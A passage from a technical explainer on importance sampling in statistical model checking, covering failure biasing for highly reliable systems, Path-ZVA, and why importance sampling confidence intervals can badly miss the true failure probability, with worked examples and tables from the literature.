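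The second model is a chemical network in which molecules of types A and B combine to form C, which decays to D and then to E. Starting from 1,000 each of A and B, the network has around 10¹⁵ states, too many for an exact check, but needs only three commands. One rare property was that the number of D molecules ever reaches 470. Random multipliers produced a first success within ten tries, and 20 updates of 1,000 runs each followed. Jégourel and colleagues estimated that this reduced the variance by a factor of about 10⁷.

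This number is less secure than the one for the repair model because it relies on the sample variance, which can be far too low in importance sampling. In this experiment, the first set of multipliers gave a very low variance that later batches showed to be wrong. Legay and colleagues report that they confirmed the probability estimates with independent simulations. During the optimisation, the quality of the estimate sometimes improved while the number of successful runs fell. This fits the table above, where the best altered model isn't always the one with the most failures.

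Users can also set the multipliers by hand. In Plasma Lab, the same group's statistical model checker, they write a sampling rate in braces next to a command, according to Inria's *RML with importance sampling*. They can also replace the rate of a single outcome within a command.

### When one parameter per command is too coarse

A multiplier changes its command by the same factor in every state, while the ideal change depends on the state. This limitation has little effect for the hazard count. The multipliers can't make a rise certain when the count is 1 and keep its probability at 0.9 elsewhere, so the analyst needs 13 runs instead of one.

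The loss can be much larger. Consider a thermostat whose temperature moves one degree at a time, towards the set point with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. A run starts at the set point and ends when the temperature either returns there or is 8 degrees off in either direction. The failure probability is the same as for the hazard count. The model has two commands, "warmer" and "cooler". Favouring "warmer" by 81 to 1 makes overheating common, but below the set point the temperature then moves further away only once in 730 steps, so failures by cold become very rare. Overheating and cold each account for half of all failures, so the objective treats the two commands alike. Since the optimum is unique, it must give them equal multipliers, which leaves the original model unchanged. The algorithm therefore samples fewer failures as it approaches its optimum, where it is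 plain simulation. If the early batches happened to contain only overheating runs, it could instead settle on favouring "warmer" and report about half of the true p.

In *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Hansen, Wrage and colleagues describe the same weakness in a related setting: shifting the parameters of an input distribution is ineffective when the inputs that cause the event form separate regions.

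Rewriting the thermostat model with separate commands above and below the set point solves the problem. The algorithm then has four multipliers instead of two, so it can push the temperature away from the set point on both sides. Jégourel and colleagues likewise note that an equivalent description of a system may yield a better altered model. But someone has to know where to divide the commands, and fitting each new parameter requires failing runs.

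Other methods let the alteration depend on the state from the start. Grace, Kroese and Sandmann (2014), in *Automated State-Dependent Importance Sampling for Markov Jump Processes*, do this for models such as chemical reactions. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) bases the form of its approximation of h on the minimal cut sets of an industrial system, the smallest groups of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. It again uses cross-entropy to fit the approximation, and its success depends on choosing a good family of approximations. For agents that make many decisions in a row, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, found that existing importance sampling approaches did not scale to large state spaces and long runs.

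## How are systems with very reliable parts steered towards failure?

Many machines fail only when several parts are broken at once, and each part rarely breaks and is quickly repaired. For models of such machines, reliability engineers use failure biasing, which alters the probabilities by a rule the analyst sets before the first run, so it needs no fitting.

Researchers call such models highly reliable Markovian systems. *Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama, 2001) gives each type of component a failure rate of a·ε^b, where ε is a small number and a and b are positive constants for that type. (This ε is unrelated to the precision ε of the stopping rules.) A type with b = 2 therefore fails far less often than a type with b = 1. Repair rates don't depend on ε. The theory describes how a method behaves as ε shrinks towards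 zero.

A run starts with every unit working and ends when the system fails or when every unit works again. The failure probability p is the chance that a run ends in system failure. Estimating p requires only the order of events, not their timing, so the simulator can choose each event with probability equal to its rate divided by the total rate of all events possible in the current state. It takes 1/p runs on average to see a system failure, so the mean time to failure is the mean duration of a run divided by p.

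### Three A units and one B unit

Suppose a system has three A units that each fail once in 1,000 hours on average, and one B unit that fails once in a million hours. A single repairer needs an hour on average to fix a unit. The system is down when B is down or when all three A units are down. With ε = 0.001, each A unit fails at rate ε per hour and B at rate ε² per hour.

The first event in every run is a unit failure. B fails first with probability ε²/(3ε + ε²), or about ε/3, and the system fails with it. Otherwise an A unit fails first, and the system survives unless B fails (probability about ε²) or both other A units fail (about 2ε²) before the repair. So p is about ε/3 + 3ε². Solving the equations exactly gives 3.36 × 10⁻⁴, or one run in 2,974. The average run lasts 334 hours, so the mean time to failure is 994,000 hours, slightly less than B's own mean of one million hours.

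### Simple and balanced biasing

The original method, now called simple failure biasing, dates to work by Lewis and Böhm in 1984. In every state where both failures and repairs are possible, it gives failures a fixed total probability, typically ½, and gives repairs the rest. Within each group, the events keep their original proportions. For the hazard count, where a rise is the only kind of failure, a probability of ½ produces the fair coin, which needs 4,400 runs for a relative error of 10 percent.

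It hardly helps the A/B system. Once an A unit is down, the probability of another failure rises from 0.002 to ½, and about a third of all runs end with three broken A units. But when every unit is working there is nothing to repair, so the first step keeps its original probabilities and B still fails first in only one run in 3,001. These runs have weight 1 and account for nearly all of p. They contribute ε/3 to the average of (z · L)², while p² is about ε²/9, so the squared relative error of a single run is about 3/ε, the same as in plain simulation.

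Balanced failure biasing also gives failures a total probability of ½, but it divides this equally among the possible failure transitions. When every unit works, it divides the whole probability of 1 among them in the same way. B now fails first in half of all runs, each with a weight of (ε/3)/½ = 2ε/3. The average of (z · L)² is therefore about 2ε²/9, which is twice p², and the squared relative error is about 1 however small ε becomes. The exact figures for a relative error of 10 percent are:

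| ε | p | Plain simulation | Simple biasing | Balanced biasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.62 × 10⁻³ | 27,500 runs | 25,300 runs | 78 runs |
| 0.001 | 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 297,000 runs | 295,000 runs | 97 runs |
| 0.0001 | 3.34 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.00 million runs | 2.99 million runs | 100 runs |

Simple biasing can also give a wrong estimate that looks precise. With ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 runs, there is a 72 percent chance that B fails first in none of them. The estimate then usually comes from runs with three broken A units and is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, some 1,700 times too low. Its estimated error is still below 2 percent, because a quarter of all runs contribute to it. Plain simulation would most likely have returned 0, which is clearly not a precise estimate.

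### The computing-system benchmark

Goyal, Shahabuddin and colleagues (1989), in *A Unified Framework for Simulating Markovian Models of Highly Dependable Systems*, compared the two forms on a model that has since become a standard test. It has two sets of four processors, two sets of two controllers and six clusters of four disks. The system works as long as it has one processor and one controller from each set and three disks from each cluster. On average, a processor fails once in 1,000 hours, a controller once in 20,000 and a disk once in 60,000, so processors account for 93 percent of all component failures. Yet controller or disk failures nearly always cause the system to fail, because two failures in the same controller set or disk cluster are enough.

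Goyal and colleagues estimated the mean time to failure, about 22 million hours, using about a million simulated events for each method. The 90 percent confidence interval was ±164.5 percent for plain simulation, ±43.7 percent for simple biasing and ±2.3 percent for balanced biasing. A single observed system failure gives an interval of ±164.5 percent, so the figure for plain simulation is itself very uncertain.

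In another version, where all types have the same redundancy and similar failure rates, simple biasing did almost as well as balanced biasing (±7.0 against ±5.7 percent). The best method there gave extra probability to failures of any type that already had a unit down.

Nicola and colleagues cite a later test that estimated the unbalanced system's unavailability, the long-run share of time that it is down. Unavailability equals the mean downtime per run divided by the mean length of a run. Only the downtime depends on rare events, so the test used 100,000 biased runs to estimate the downtime and 100,000 plain runs to estimate the length. Balanced biasing gave an interval of ±3.8 percent, with a variance 167 times smaller than that of plain simulation. After accounting for computing effort, it was 415 times more efficient. For the mean time to failure, the interval was ±6.5 percent.

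### When the relative error stays bounded

A method has bounded relative error if its relative error for a fixed number of runs stays below some limit as ε shrinks. In *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems* (1994), Shahabuddin proved that balanced biasing has this property in general, but that simple biasing may lack it for a large class of systems.

Suppose p is of order ε^r, meaning that it stays within constant factors of ε^r as ε shrinks. Suppose also that a path to failure has an original probability of order ε^m and an altered probability of order ε^k. Its contribution to the average of (z · L)² is the square of the original probability divided by the altered one, which is of order ε^(2m−k). If 2m − k is smaller than 2r, the ratio of this contribution to p² grows without bound as ε shrinks, and so does the relative error.

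Balanced biasing gives each path to failure a probability that doesn't shrink with ε, so k is 0. No path's probability exceeds p, so m is at least r and the condition holds. The proof also has to cover the infinitely many paths that include repairs. Under simple biasing, m, k and r are all 1 for the path on which B fails first. The condition fails because 2m − k is 1, which is less than 2r = 2.

Nakayama's *A Characterization of the Simple Failure-Biasing Method* (1994) gives the exact condition under which simple failure biasing has bounded relative error. The condition constrains some secondary paths to failure as well as the most likely ones. Suppose p is of order ε² and some path has probability of order ε³. This path accounts for a vanishing share of p, but if its probability under the altered model is also of order ε³, it contributes a term of order ε³ to the estimator's second moment,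 which should be no larger than order ε⁴. Nakayama's *General conditions for bounded relative error* (1996) gives a necessary condition for any importance sampling scheme, and a necessary and sufficient one for a class that includes every failure biasing method known at the time. A trustworthy confidence interval requires stronger conditions than these.

The usual analysis of balanced biasing assumes that some repair is possible whenever a unit is down. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, simulated a system that breaks this assumption. It has five units of type 1 and two of type 2, and the repairer ignores type 1 units until two of them are down. While only one is down, a type 2 unit typically makes about 50 round trips of failure and repair before a second type 1 unit fails. Balanced biasing lowers the probability of each round trip from about 0.98 to ¼. Runs with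 many round trips therefore become rare, and each trip multiplies the run's weight by nearly four. For ε = 10⁻⁵, balanced biasing gave an estimate of 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ with an interval of ±20 percent, while the true value is 1.96 × 10⁻⁵.

### Why the bound can still be large

Even when relative error is bounded, the bound can be large, and it grows quickly with redundancy. If the original probability of a rise in the hazard count shrinks towards zero and the simulation uses a fair coin, nearly all of p comes from seven rises in a row, which happen in one of every 128 simulated runs on average. The squared relative error of a single run approaches 127, so a relative error of 10 percent takes 12,700 runs however rare failure becomes. Each additional level doubles this number, so a machine that fails at a count of 20 would need 52 million runs.

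The problem is worse with several types of component, because balanced biasing also gives probability to component failures that don't contribute to system failure. In an example by L'Ecuyer and Tuffin, there are three types with twelve units each, and the system fails when any type has fewer than two working units, which takes eleven failures of that type. If failures have a total probability of ½, balanced biasing produces eleven failures in a row of a given type with probability ⅓ × (1/6)¹⁰, or once in 181 million runs. With about a million runs and ε = 0.001, L'Ecuyer and Tuffin got an estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, while the true value is 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸.

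Balanced biasing can perform worse than plain simulation. Nicola and colleagues found this for a communication network with many redundant links, whose components last only about 27 to 40 times as long as their repairs take, so ε is not very small. Reijsbergen and colleagues found it for a fault-tolerant database. In two minutes, their program completed 32 million plain runs but only 27,000 biased ones, mainly because a failure probability of ½ makes runs much longer. The plain runs gave a narrower confidence interval.

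### Distances and cancelling weights

Failure-distance biasing, which Carrasco introduced in 1992, puts less probability on failures that do little to bring the system down. A state's failure distance is the smallest number of further component failures that would bring the system down. The method groups the possible failures by how much they reduce this distance and gives the more critical groups a larger share of the failure probability. In the A/B system the distance is 1 from the start, because the failure of B alone brings the system down. A failure of B reduces the distance to 0, while a failure of an A unit leaves it unchanged, so the method gives B's failure the larger share.

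Finding the distances requires the system's minimal cut sets. Listing them all is NP-hard, so users have to limit the number they consider. The distance also counts failures without regard to their rates. If B failed at rate ε⁴ instead of ε², it would cause almost none of the system's failures, but the method would still steer towards it. Nicola and colleagues note that the distance reflects how close the system is to failure only in balanced systems where one failure doesn't trigger others.

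Balanced likelihood ratio methods, by Alexopoulos and Shultes, make the weight factors from failures and repairs cancel. Whenever a component fails, the simulator stores the factor that the failure contributed to the run's weight. It later adjusts the probability of a repair so that the repair contributes the inverse factor. The factors in the swapped hazard chain already cancel this way, since a rise contributes 1/9 and a fall contributes 9.

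The weight of a run therefore never exceeds 1. The average of (z · L)² equals p times the average weight of failing runs, so it is at most p. For plain simulation it is exactly p, so the variance per run can't be higher than with plain simulation. Balanced biasing has no similar guarantee.

The methods did much better than balanced biasing on the redundant network. On the computing system, the version without cut sets did worse than balanced biasing, but a version that favours components in minimal cut sets gave a clearly better estimate of the mean time to failure. But a weight below 1 doesn't ensure that simulations reach failure. In L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's example with twelve units of each type, a balanced likelihood ratio method returned 2.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which was further from the true value than the estimate from balanced biasing.

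### Steering by the most likely paths

All these rules choose probabilities without estimating h(s), the probability of failing from state s. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin instead approximate h(s) by the probability of the most likely path from s to failure, and use this approximation in the formula for the zero-variance measure. The path is easy to find with a shortest-path algorithm, where a step of probability q has length −log q. They also raise the approximation to a power, chosen to match a rough first estimate of p.

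For twelve units of each type and ε = 0.001, this gave the correct 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, and about 60 runs would be enough for a relative error of 10 percent. With ε = 0.1, the same relative error would take more than 400,000 runs. When components are less reliable, many longer paths with repairs together make up a large part of p, and a single path no longer represents them.

Path-ZVA, the method of Reijsbergen and colleagues, uses only the powers of ε. It gives each transition an exponent, typically 0 for repairs and 1 or more for failures, and looks for the path to failure with the smallest total exponent d. It then approximates h by ε^d.

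In the A/B system, d is 2 when one A unit is down, because either B or both remaining A units must fail, and 1 when two A units are down. Returning to the all-working state gets the value 0, so no run ends safely. From the start, B then fails first with probability 1/(1 + 3ε), which is 99.7 percent for ε = 0.001. A single run has a relative error of 11 percent, so two runs are enough to bring it below 10 percent.

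A second version sums the original probabilities of all paths with the smallest exponent. This gives 3ε² for the state with one A unit down, and the probability that B fails first becomes 99.1 percent, almost exactly the ideal value. The weights of all the common failing runs are then within 0.3 percent of p. Reijsbergen and colleagues prove that the first version has bounded relative error and that the relative error of the second goes to zero as ε does. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin show that neither simple nor balanced biasing can make the relative error go to zero.

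The search for paths moves outward from the start and stops at states whose probability of being reached is of a higher order in ε than the probability of failure, so it doesn't have to cover the whole state space. If a simulated run leaves the explored region, the simulator goes back to the original probabilities. When the search finds a loop of likely transitions, like the round trips of the type 2 unit, it solves a small set of equations and removes the loop from the chain.

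Reijsbergen and colleagues compared methods on two systems from the literature, a database with 14.8 billion states and a control system with 1.9 trillion. Their search examined about 1,100 states of the database and 3,000 of the control system. The unavailability is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the database and 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the control system, and the table gives the 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Database | Control system |
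|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | ±8.1% | ±50.7% |
| Balanced biasing | ±14.9% | ±77.8% |
| Path-ZVA, second version | ±0.19% | ±0.38% |
| Balanced failure-distance method (Carrasco, 2006) | ±0.23% | ±0.15% |

The first three methods had two minutes of simulation each. For the control system, Path-ZVA needed another eight minutes to search for paths. Carrasco's figures come from different hardware, where his method ran for 112 seconds on the database and 319 seconds on the control system. Even allowing for the longer time, his method was more precise than Path-ZVA on the control system, because it computes distances for all states, while Path-ZVA explores a region that many failing runs leave. His method doesn't work for systems with loops of likely transitions.

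A repair strategy counts as a policy here because it decides which broken unit to fix next. Reijsbergen and colleagues compared four strategies for a database system whose disks take much longer to repair than its other parts. At ε = 0.01, the system failed in about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ of runs when a single repairer fixed processors first. It failed about seven times as often when the repairer fixed disks first or fixed units in the order they broke, because a second processor or controller could then fail while the repairer was busy with a disk.

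For three of the strategies, the model has 421,875 states, and PRISM typically solved it exactly within a second, faster than the simulation. Taking units in order of arrival requires the state to include the order in which they broke, which raises the number of states to 2.1 billion. PRISM gave no result for that strategy, while Path-ZVA took 47 seconds and gave an interval of ±6 percent.

The user still has to choose ε, because a real model gives its probabilities as numbers, not as powers of ε. If every transition has exponent 0, the algorithm treats the model as one large loop and tries to solve it exactly. If ε is just below 1 and the exponents are very large, the simulation concentrates on the single most likely path and can underestimate p. Reijsbergen and colleagues fix ε, for instance at 0.001, and write each probability as a constant times ε raised to the smallest exponent that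 keeps the constant above ε.

### Requirements with a deadline

A requirement such as "no system failure within 10 hours" needs another step, because failure biasing changes the order of events but not the time between them. In the A/B system with ε = 0.001, the chance that any unit fails within 10 hours is only 3 percent. Lewis and Böhm's solution, called forcing, samples the time of the first failure conditional on it falling before the deadline, and multiplies the weight by the probability that it does. Balanced biasing with forcing has bounded relative error when the deadline is short compared with the lifetimes of the components.

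The probability of failure before a long deadline is harder to estimate, because the variance of the weight grows roughly exponentially with the number of events in a run, and a long run includes many breakdowns and repairs. Nicola and colleagues recommend estimating upper and lower bounds on this probability instead. The bounds depend only on quantities from single runs between one all-working state and the next, which biasing estimates well, and they are close to the true probability when components are highly reliable.

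Time matters even more when failure depends on a physical process. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* studies a pool of water that cools spent nuclear fuel, with three cooling lines and an emergency generator for each. The system fails only if components break and the water then heats up, boils and evaporates to a critical level before repairs restore the cooling, all within a fixed period. The method's approximation of h uses only the components' status, but it greatly reduced the variance for both configurations of the pool.

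## Why can an importance sampling confidence interval be badly wrong?

Most users of importance sampling report a normal 95 percent interval, the average of z · L over N runs plus or minus 1.96 · S/√N, where S is the sample standard deviation. This works if S is close to the true standard deviation σ and the average is roughly normally distributed. Rare runs with huge weights break both conditions. Until the sample includes such a run, the data contain no sign that these runs exist, and S can be thousands of times too small.

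### Two routes to failure

Suppose a system can fail in two ways, and the altered model favours the wrong one:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original model | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Probability in the altered model | 0.9 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Weight of a run | 1.11 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 |

Suppose the true failure probability p is 10⁻⁶, with nine out of ten real failures coming by route B and the rest by route A. In 1,000 runs sampled from the altered distribution, there is a 99 percent chance that route B never occurs. About 900 runs then fail by route A, all with the same weight, so the estimate is close to 10⁻⁷. The confidence interval runs from about 0.98 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.02 × 10⁻⁷, but the true p is ten times higher.

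In the other 1 percent of experiments, a run by route B adds 0.09/1,000 to the average. The estimate rises to 9 × 10⁻⁵, ninety times too high, and the interval becomes wide enough to contain the true value. The coverage of this "95 percent" interval is therefore about 1 percent. The estimator is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates.

The altered model nevertheless has a lower variance than plain simulation. The average of (z · L)² is

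(10⁻⁷)²/0.9 + (9 × 10⁻⁷)²/10⁻⁵ ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁸

and subtracting p² hardly changes it. The variance of a plain run is about 10⁻⁶, which is twelve times larger. A relative error of 10 percent thus takes 8.1 million altered runs instead of 100 million plain ones. With only 1,000 runs both methods fail, but plain simulation almost always returns 0, while the altered model returns a number with an estimated relative error of 1 percent, when its true relative error is 900 percent. Coverage rises only as route B starts to appear, to 63 percent at 100,000 runs and 93 percent at a million.

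Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, studied the general case by letting the number of runs grow as a power of 1/p. If the altered model is a poor choice and the runs are too few, either the simulation produces no failures or its estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event inside the real one, which here is "failure by route A".

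### Aiming at the most likely path

Large deviations theory describes how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink and identifies the most likely path to such an event. A standard method alters the model so that runs follow that path. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that this method can fail badly. In their examples, the variance can shrink more slowly than that of plain simulation, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. The events in these examples can happen in more than one way, and Glasserman and Wang instead propose estimators that give explicit weight to the less likely paths.

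The thermostat can fail by heat or by cold. If the altered model favours "warmer" by 81 to 1, a run that fails by cold has a probability of about 10⁻²² in the simulation, and the variance of a single run is at least 400 trillion times that of plain simulation. No experiment would reveal this, because each would return about half of the true p with a narrow interval around it. Dean and Dupuis (2007) likewise warn in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* that the instability may stay invisible until the simulation has produced massive amounts of data.

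Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that the variance can also be too strict a criterion, because a neglected path may inflate it only through runs that no realistic experiment would contain. They propose requiring instead that the estimate be close to p with high probability, for a number of runs that grows only moderately as the event becomes rarer. Under standard large deviations assumptions, aiming at the most likely path alone meets this requirement. They are concerned with high-dimensional problems, such as safety tests of autonomous vehicles, where finding every important path may be infeasible. They also warn of underestimation, and consider it safer to cover all the paths where possible.

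The harm from missing a route depends on its share of p. Suppose route B had an original probability of 10⁻⁹ and route A had the rest of the 10⁻⁶. Missing B would make the estimate 0.1 percent too low, which is negligible beside an interval of ±2 percent. If B had 10⁻⁷, the estimate would be 10 percent too low and the interval would miss p again, though the error would matter less in practice. The data can't distinguish these cases, because none of the sampled runs took route B.

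### Conditions on the weights

Theorists have looked for properties that keep the interval reliable as failure becomes rarer. Let Y = z · L be the result of one altered run, with mean p and standard deviation σ, and let ε be the small number that sets the failure rates. Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, in *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, compare several such properties, of which these three matter most for the interval:

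- Bounded relative error, the fixed limit on σ/p that balanced biasing achieves, keeps the relative width of the interval under control, provided that the user knows σ.
- Bounded normal approximation means that the average of |Y − p|³, divided by σ³, stays below a fixed limit.
- Bounded relative error of the empirical variance means that S² has a bounded relative error as an estimate of σ². This depends on the average of (Y − p)⁴, divided by σ⁴.

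The second property comes from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits the distance between the distribution of a standardised average and the normal distribution. The distance is at most

a · (average of |Y − p|³)/(σ³ · √N)

where a is a constant, and the error in coverage is at most twice this distance. If the ratio of moments stays bounded, a given number of runs keeps the coverage error under the same limit however rare failure becomes. For the two routes, the ratio is 316. Taking a = 0.8, which is valid when the user knows σ, the limit on the coverage error exceeds 100 percent until about 256,000 runs, so it guarantees nothing for 1,000. The ratio for the fourth power is about 100,000, which gives S² a relative error of 1,000 percent after 1,000 runs.

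For highly reliable systems, all three properties reduce to conditions on single paths. As before, let a path have an original probability of order ε^m and an altered one of order ε^k. Besides its term of order ε^(2m−k) in the average of Y², it adds a term of order ε^(3m−2k) to that of Y³ and one of order ε^(4m−3k) to that of Y⁴. If p is of order ε^r and σ² of order ε^s, none of these terms may be of a larger order than the quantity it is compared with:

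| Property | Condition on every path to failure |
|---|---|
| Bounded relative error | 2m − k ≥ 2r |
| Bounded normal approximation | 3m − 2k ≥ 3s/2 |
| Bounded relative error of the empirical variance | 4m − 3k ≥ 2s |

Tuffin and colleagues proved that for these systems, under the usual kinds of failure biasing, a bounded relative error of the empirical variance implies a bounded normal approximation, which implies a bounded relative error. Neither implication works in reverse. A bounded normal approximation also implies that the paths that contribute most to the variance are not rare in the altered model, and this implies a bounded relative error. A bounded relative error implies that the paths that contribute most to p are not rare in the altered model.

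Their counterexample to the first converse has two component types, with two units each. The system usually fails by losing both units of type 1, which happens with probability of order ε⁶, and simple failure biasing makes this path common. It can also fail by losing both units of type 2, a path with m = 14 and k = 12. Since s = 12, the condition for the normal approximation holds with equality (42 − 24 = 18), but the condition for the empirical variance fails (56 − 36 = 20 < 24).

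That failure does little harm in practice. The path adds a term of order ε¹⁴ to p, which is of order ε⁶, and a term of order ε¹⁶ to the variance, which is of order ε¹², so S² is almost always accurate even if no simulation follows the path. Only a run that occurs about once in ε⁻¹² simulations would spoil the estimate.

Bounded relative error alone gives less protection. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues point out in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that it doesn't ensure a good estimate of the variance. Suppose the altered model raises the probability of one route from 0.001 to ½ and leaves another route at 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 runs the true relative error is 1.4 percent, but in 99 percent of experiments the relative error estimated from the data is 1.0 percent. The interval still covers p about 95 percent of the time, because the second route contributes only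 a thousandth of p. However, comparing this method with another by their estimated variances would favour this one too much. An earlier paper of the same title by the same group (Blanchet, Glynn and colleagues, 2007) extends the idea to higher moments. If σ and p shrink at the same rate, a bound on the average of Y⁴ relative to p⁴ is enough to make S² reliable.

None of these properties determines how large the limits are. Balanced biasing satisfies all three conditions in the table because k is 0 for every path, but its estimate was still far too low for the system with twelve units of each type.

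### How many runs are enough

The variance gives a sufficient number of runs, but often far more than necessary. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that about e^D runs are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate of p, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance that the cross-entropy method minimises. This holds provided that log(ideal probability/altered probability), whose average is D, stays close to that average. For plain simulation, D equals log(1/p), which gives the familiar 1/p runs.

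*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the logarithm dampens the influence of rare, large weights, which dominate the variance. This is why the hazard chain that rises with probability 0.99 can still be useful despite its infinite variance. With 1,000 runs, its estimate falls within 25 percent of p in about nine out of ten experiments.

For the two routes, D is about 10.05 and e^D is about 23,000, but 23,000 runs have only a 21 percent chance of including route B. The rule is imprecise here because the logarithm takes two very different values, −2.2 for route A and 11.4 for route B. The theorem accounts for this by adding a margin to D on the scale of the logarithm's typical spread. Here the spread is about 4, which corresponds to a factor of 60 in the number of runs.

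*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The condition uses the weight of a failing run drawn from the original model, divided by p. The estimate converges to p in relative terms exactly when this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of runs. For the two routes, nine in ten real failures have a ratio of 0.09/10⁻⁶ = 90,000, so the simulation needs many times 90,000 runs.

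Neither result can be applied directly when p is unknown, because both refer to real failures, which the analyst can't sample. Estimating D from the altered runs doesn't help, because a sample without route B gives D = 0.105, which suggests that a single run is nearly enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect this problem with any criterion that depends on an importance sampling estimate.

### Testing against a threshold

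Many users only want to know whether p is below a limit p₀. Reijsbergen, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2016), in *Hypothesis testing for rare-event simulation*, examined seven standard tests and ruled out four for weighted runs. One of the four is Wald's test, which fails because p no longer determines the probability of the observed results when many different distributions of weights have the same average. Two of the remaining tests need a known upper limit on the weights, which also makes it possible to construct confidence intervals with proven coverage.

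The last is the Chow–Robbins test, which needs only an estimate of the variance. Like the Chow–Robbins procedure, it simulates until the confidence interval is narrow enough, and it then checks which side of p₀ the interval lies on. Stopping when a 90 percent interval has a half-width of δ limits wrong decisions to 5 percent whenever p is at least δ away from p₀, if the normal approximation holds. Suppose p₀ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and δ is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the two-route example. Runs that all take route A make the interval narrow enough almost at once, so the test stops at the user's minimum number of runs. With a minimum of 100, it wrongly accepts the system 99.9 percent of the time.

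Reijsbergen and colleagues measured the error rate on a database system whose true probability, 5.03 × 10⁻⁴, they knew. It is the probability that the system goes down before full repair once a component has failed. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times and counted how often the normal 95 percent interval contained this value, which they treat as equivalent to counting correct decisions:

| Runs per experiment | Balanced biasing | Plain simulation |
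|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 89% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 87% |

The figures for plain simulation count an experiment without failures as a miss. With ten runs, more than half of the importance sampling intervals were wrong, but with 1,000 runs the coverage was correct. The largest possible weight in this model is only about 23 times p, compared with 90,000 times p in the two-route example. 1,000 runs are therefore enough to represent all the weights that matter.

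Reijsbergen and colleagues correctly argue that a test based on the normal approximation is no more dangerous than an interval based on it, but both depend on the analyst's confidence in the altered model. They note that there is generally no way to know whether the number of runs is large enough.

### What the usual diagnostics miss

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the estimated variance, the most common diagnostic, is unreliable in principle. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below that tolerance, whether or not the estimate has converged. Their upper bound on that number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but the problem also appears in small examples. In one, each sample was 100 tosses of a fair coin, weighted to represent a coin that comes up heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated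 error stayed fairly small for all sample sizes up to a million and gave a misleading picture of the actual error.

They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all weights and averaging this share over repeated experiments. If the average is below a cut-off such as 0.01, the sample is probably large enough. In the coin example, this test correctly detected samples that were too small. They proved that the share must be small once the estimate has converged, but they also give a counterexample, similar to the two routes, in which the share is small and the estimate has not converged. In the two-route example, the largest share is 1/900 in 99 percent of experiments with 1,000 runs. The average over all experiments is 0.011, just above the cut-off, because the share is close to 1 whenever route B appears. But it takes about a hundred experiments to see this, which is 100,000 runs,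 and a single sample of that size would probably include route B anyway.

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It estimates how many equally weighted runs the sample is worth. In the two-route example, it is about 900 in 99 percent of experiments, although the formula gives 0.012 when the true averages are used. Another check is that the weights of all runs, including those without a failure, must average 1. Missing route B changes this average by less than one part in a million, so the sample passes this check too.

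Repeating the experiment with new random numbers adds little. Ten experiments of 1,000 runs have a 90 percent chance of missing route B every time, and their estimates would then agree to within a few percent. Repeating it with a different altered model is a better check, but agreement still doesn't prove the estimate is right. If one analyst favours "warmer" in the thermostat and another favours "cooler", both get half of p, so their estimates agree even though both are wrong.

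Plain simulation can sometimes expose the error with a feasible number of runs. If p is 10⁻⁶, three million plain runs contain two or more failures 80 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if p is 10⁻⁷. This is 3,000 times as many runs as in the experiment being checked, but far fewer than the 100 million needed for a precise estimate. The number of runs needed grows with 1/p, so the check is impractical for very small probabilities.

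Analysts can also test the method on a smaller version of the system that a numerical model checker can solve. This catches programming errors and many bad choices of altered model, but the most important routes to failure may differ between the small and full versions. Suppose a power surge also destroys the hazard machine at the start of nine runs in ten million, and the altered chain swaps the probabilities of rises and falls but leaves the surge alone. In a small version that fails at a count of 3, the count causes a failure in 1.1 percent of runs. The surge adds less than a hundredth of a percent to that figure, so the estimate closely matches the exact answer. In the full version, which fails at 8, the surge causes most failures. But 1,000 runs have less than a 0.1 percent chance of including a surge, so the method will almost certainly return about 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ when the true value is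 about 1.09 × 10⁻⁶.

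## When can importance sampling give a guaranteed confidence interval?

The sampled runs alone can't show whether rare runs with large weights are missing, so a guarantee requires some knowledge of the model. The simplest such knowledge is an upper bound b on the weight of any failing run.

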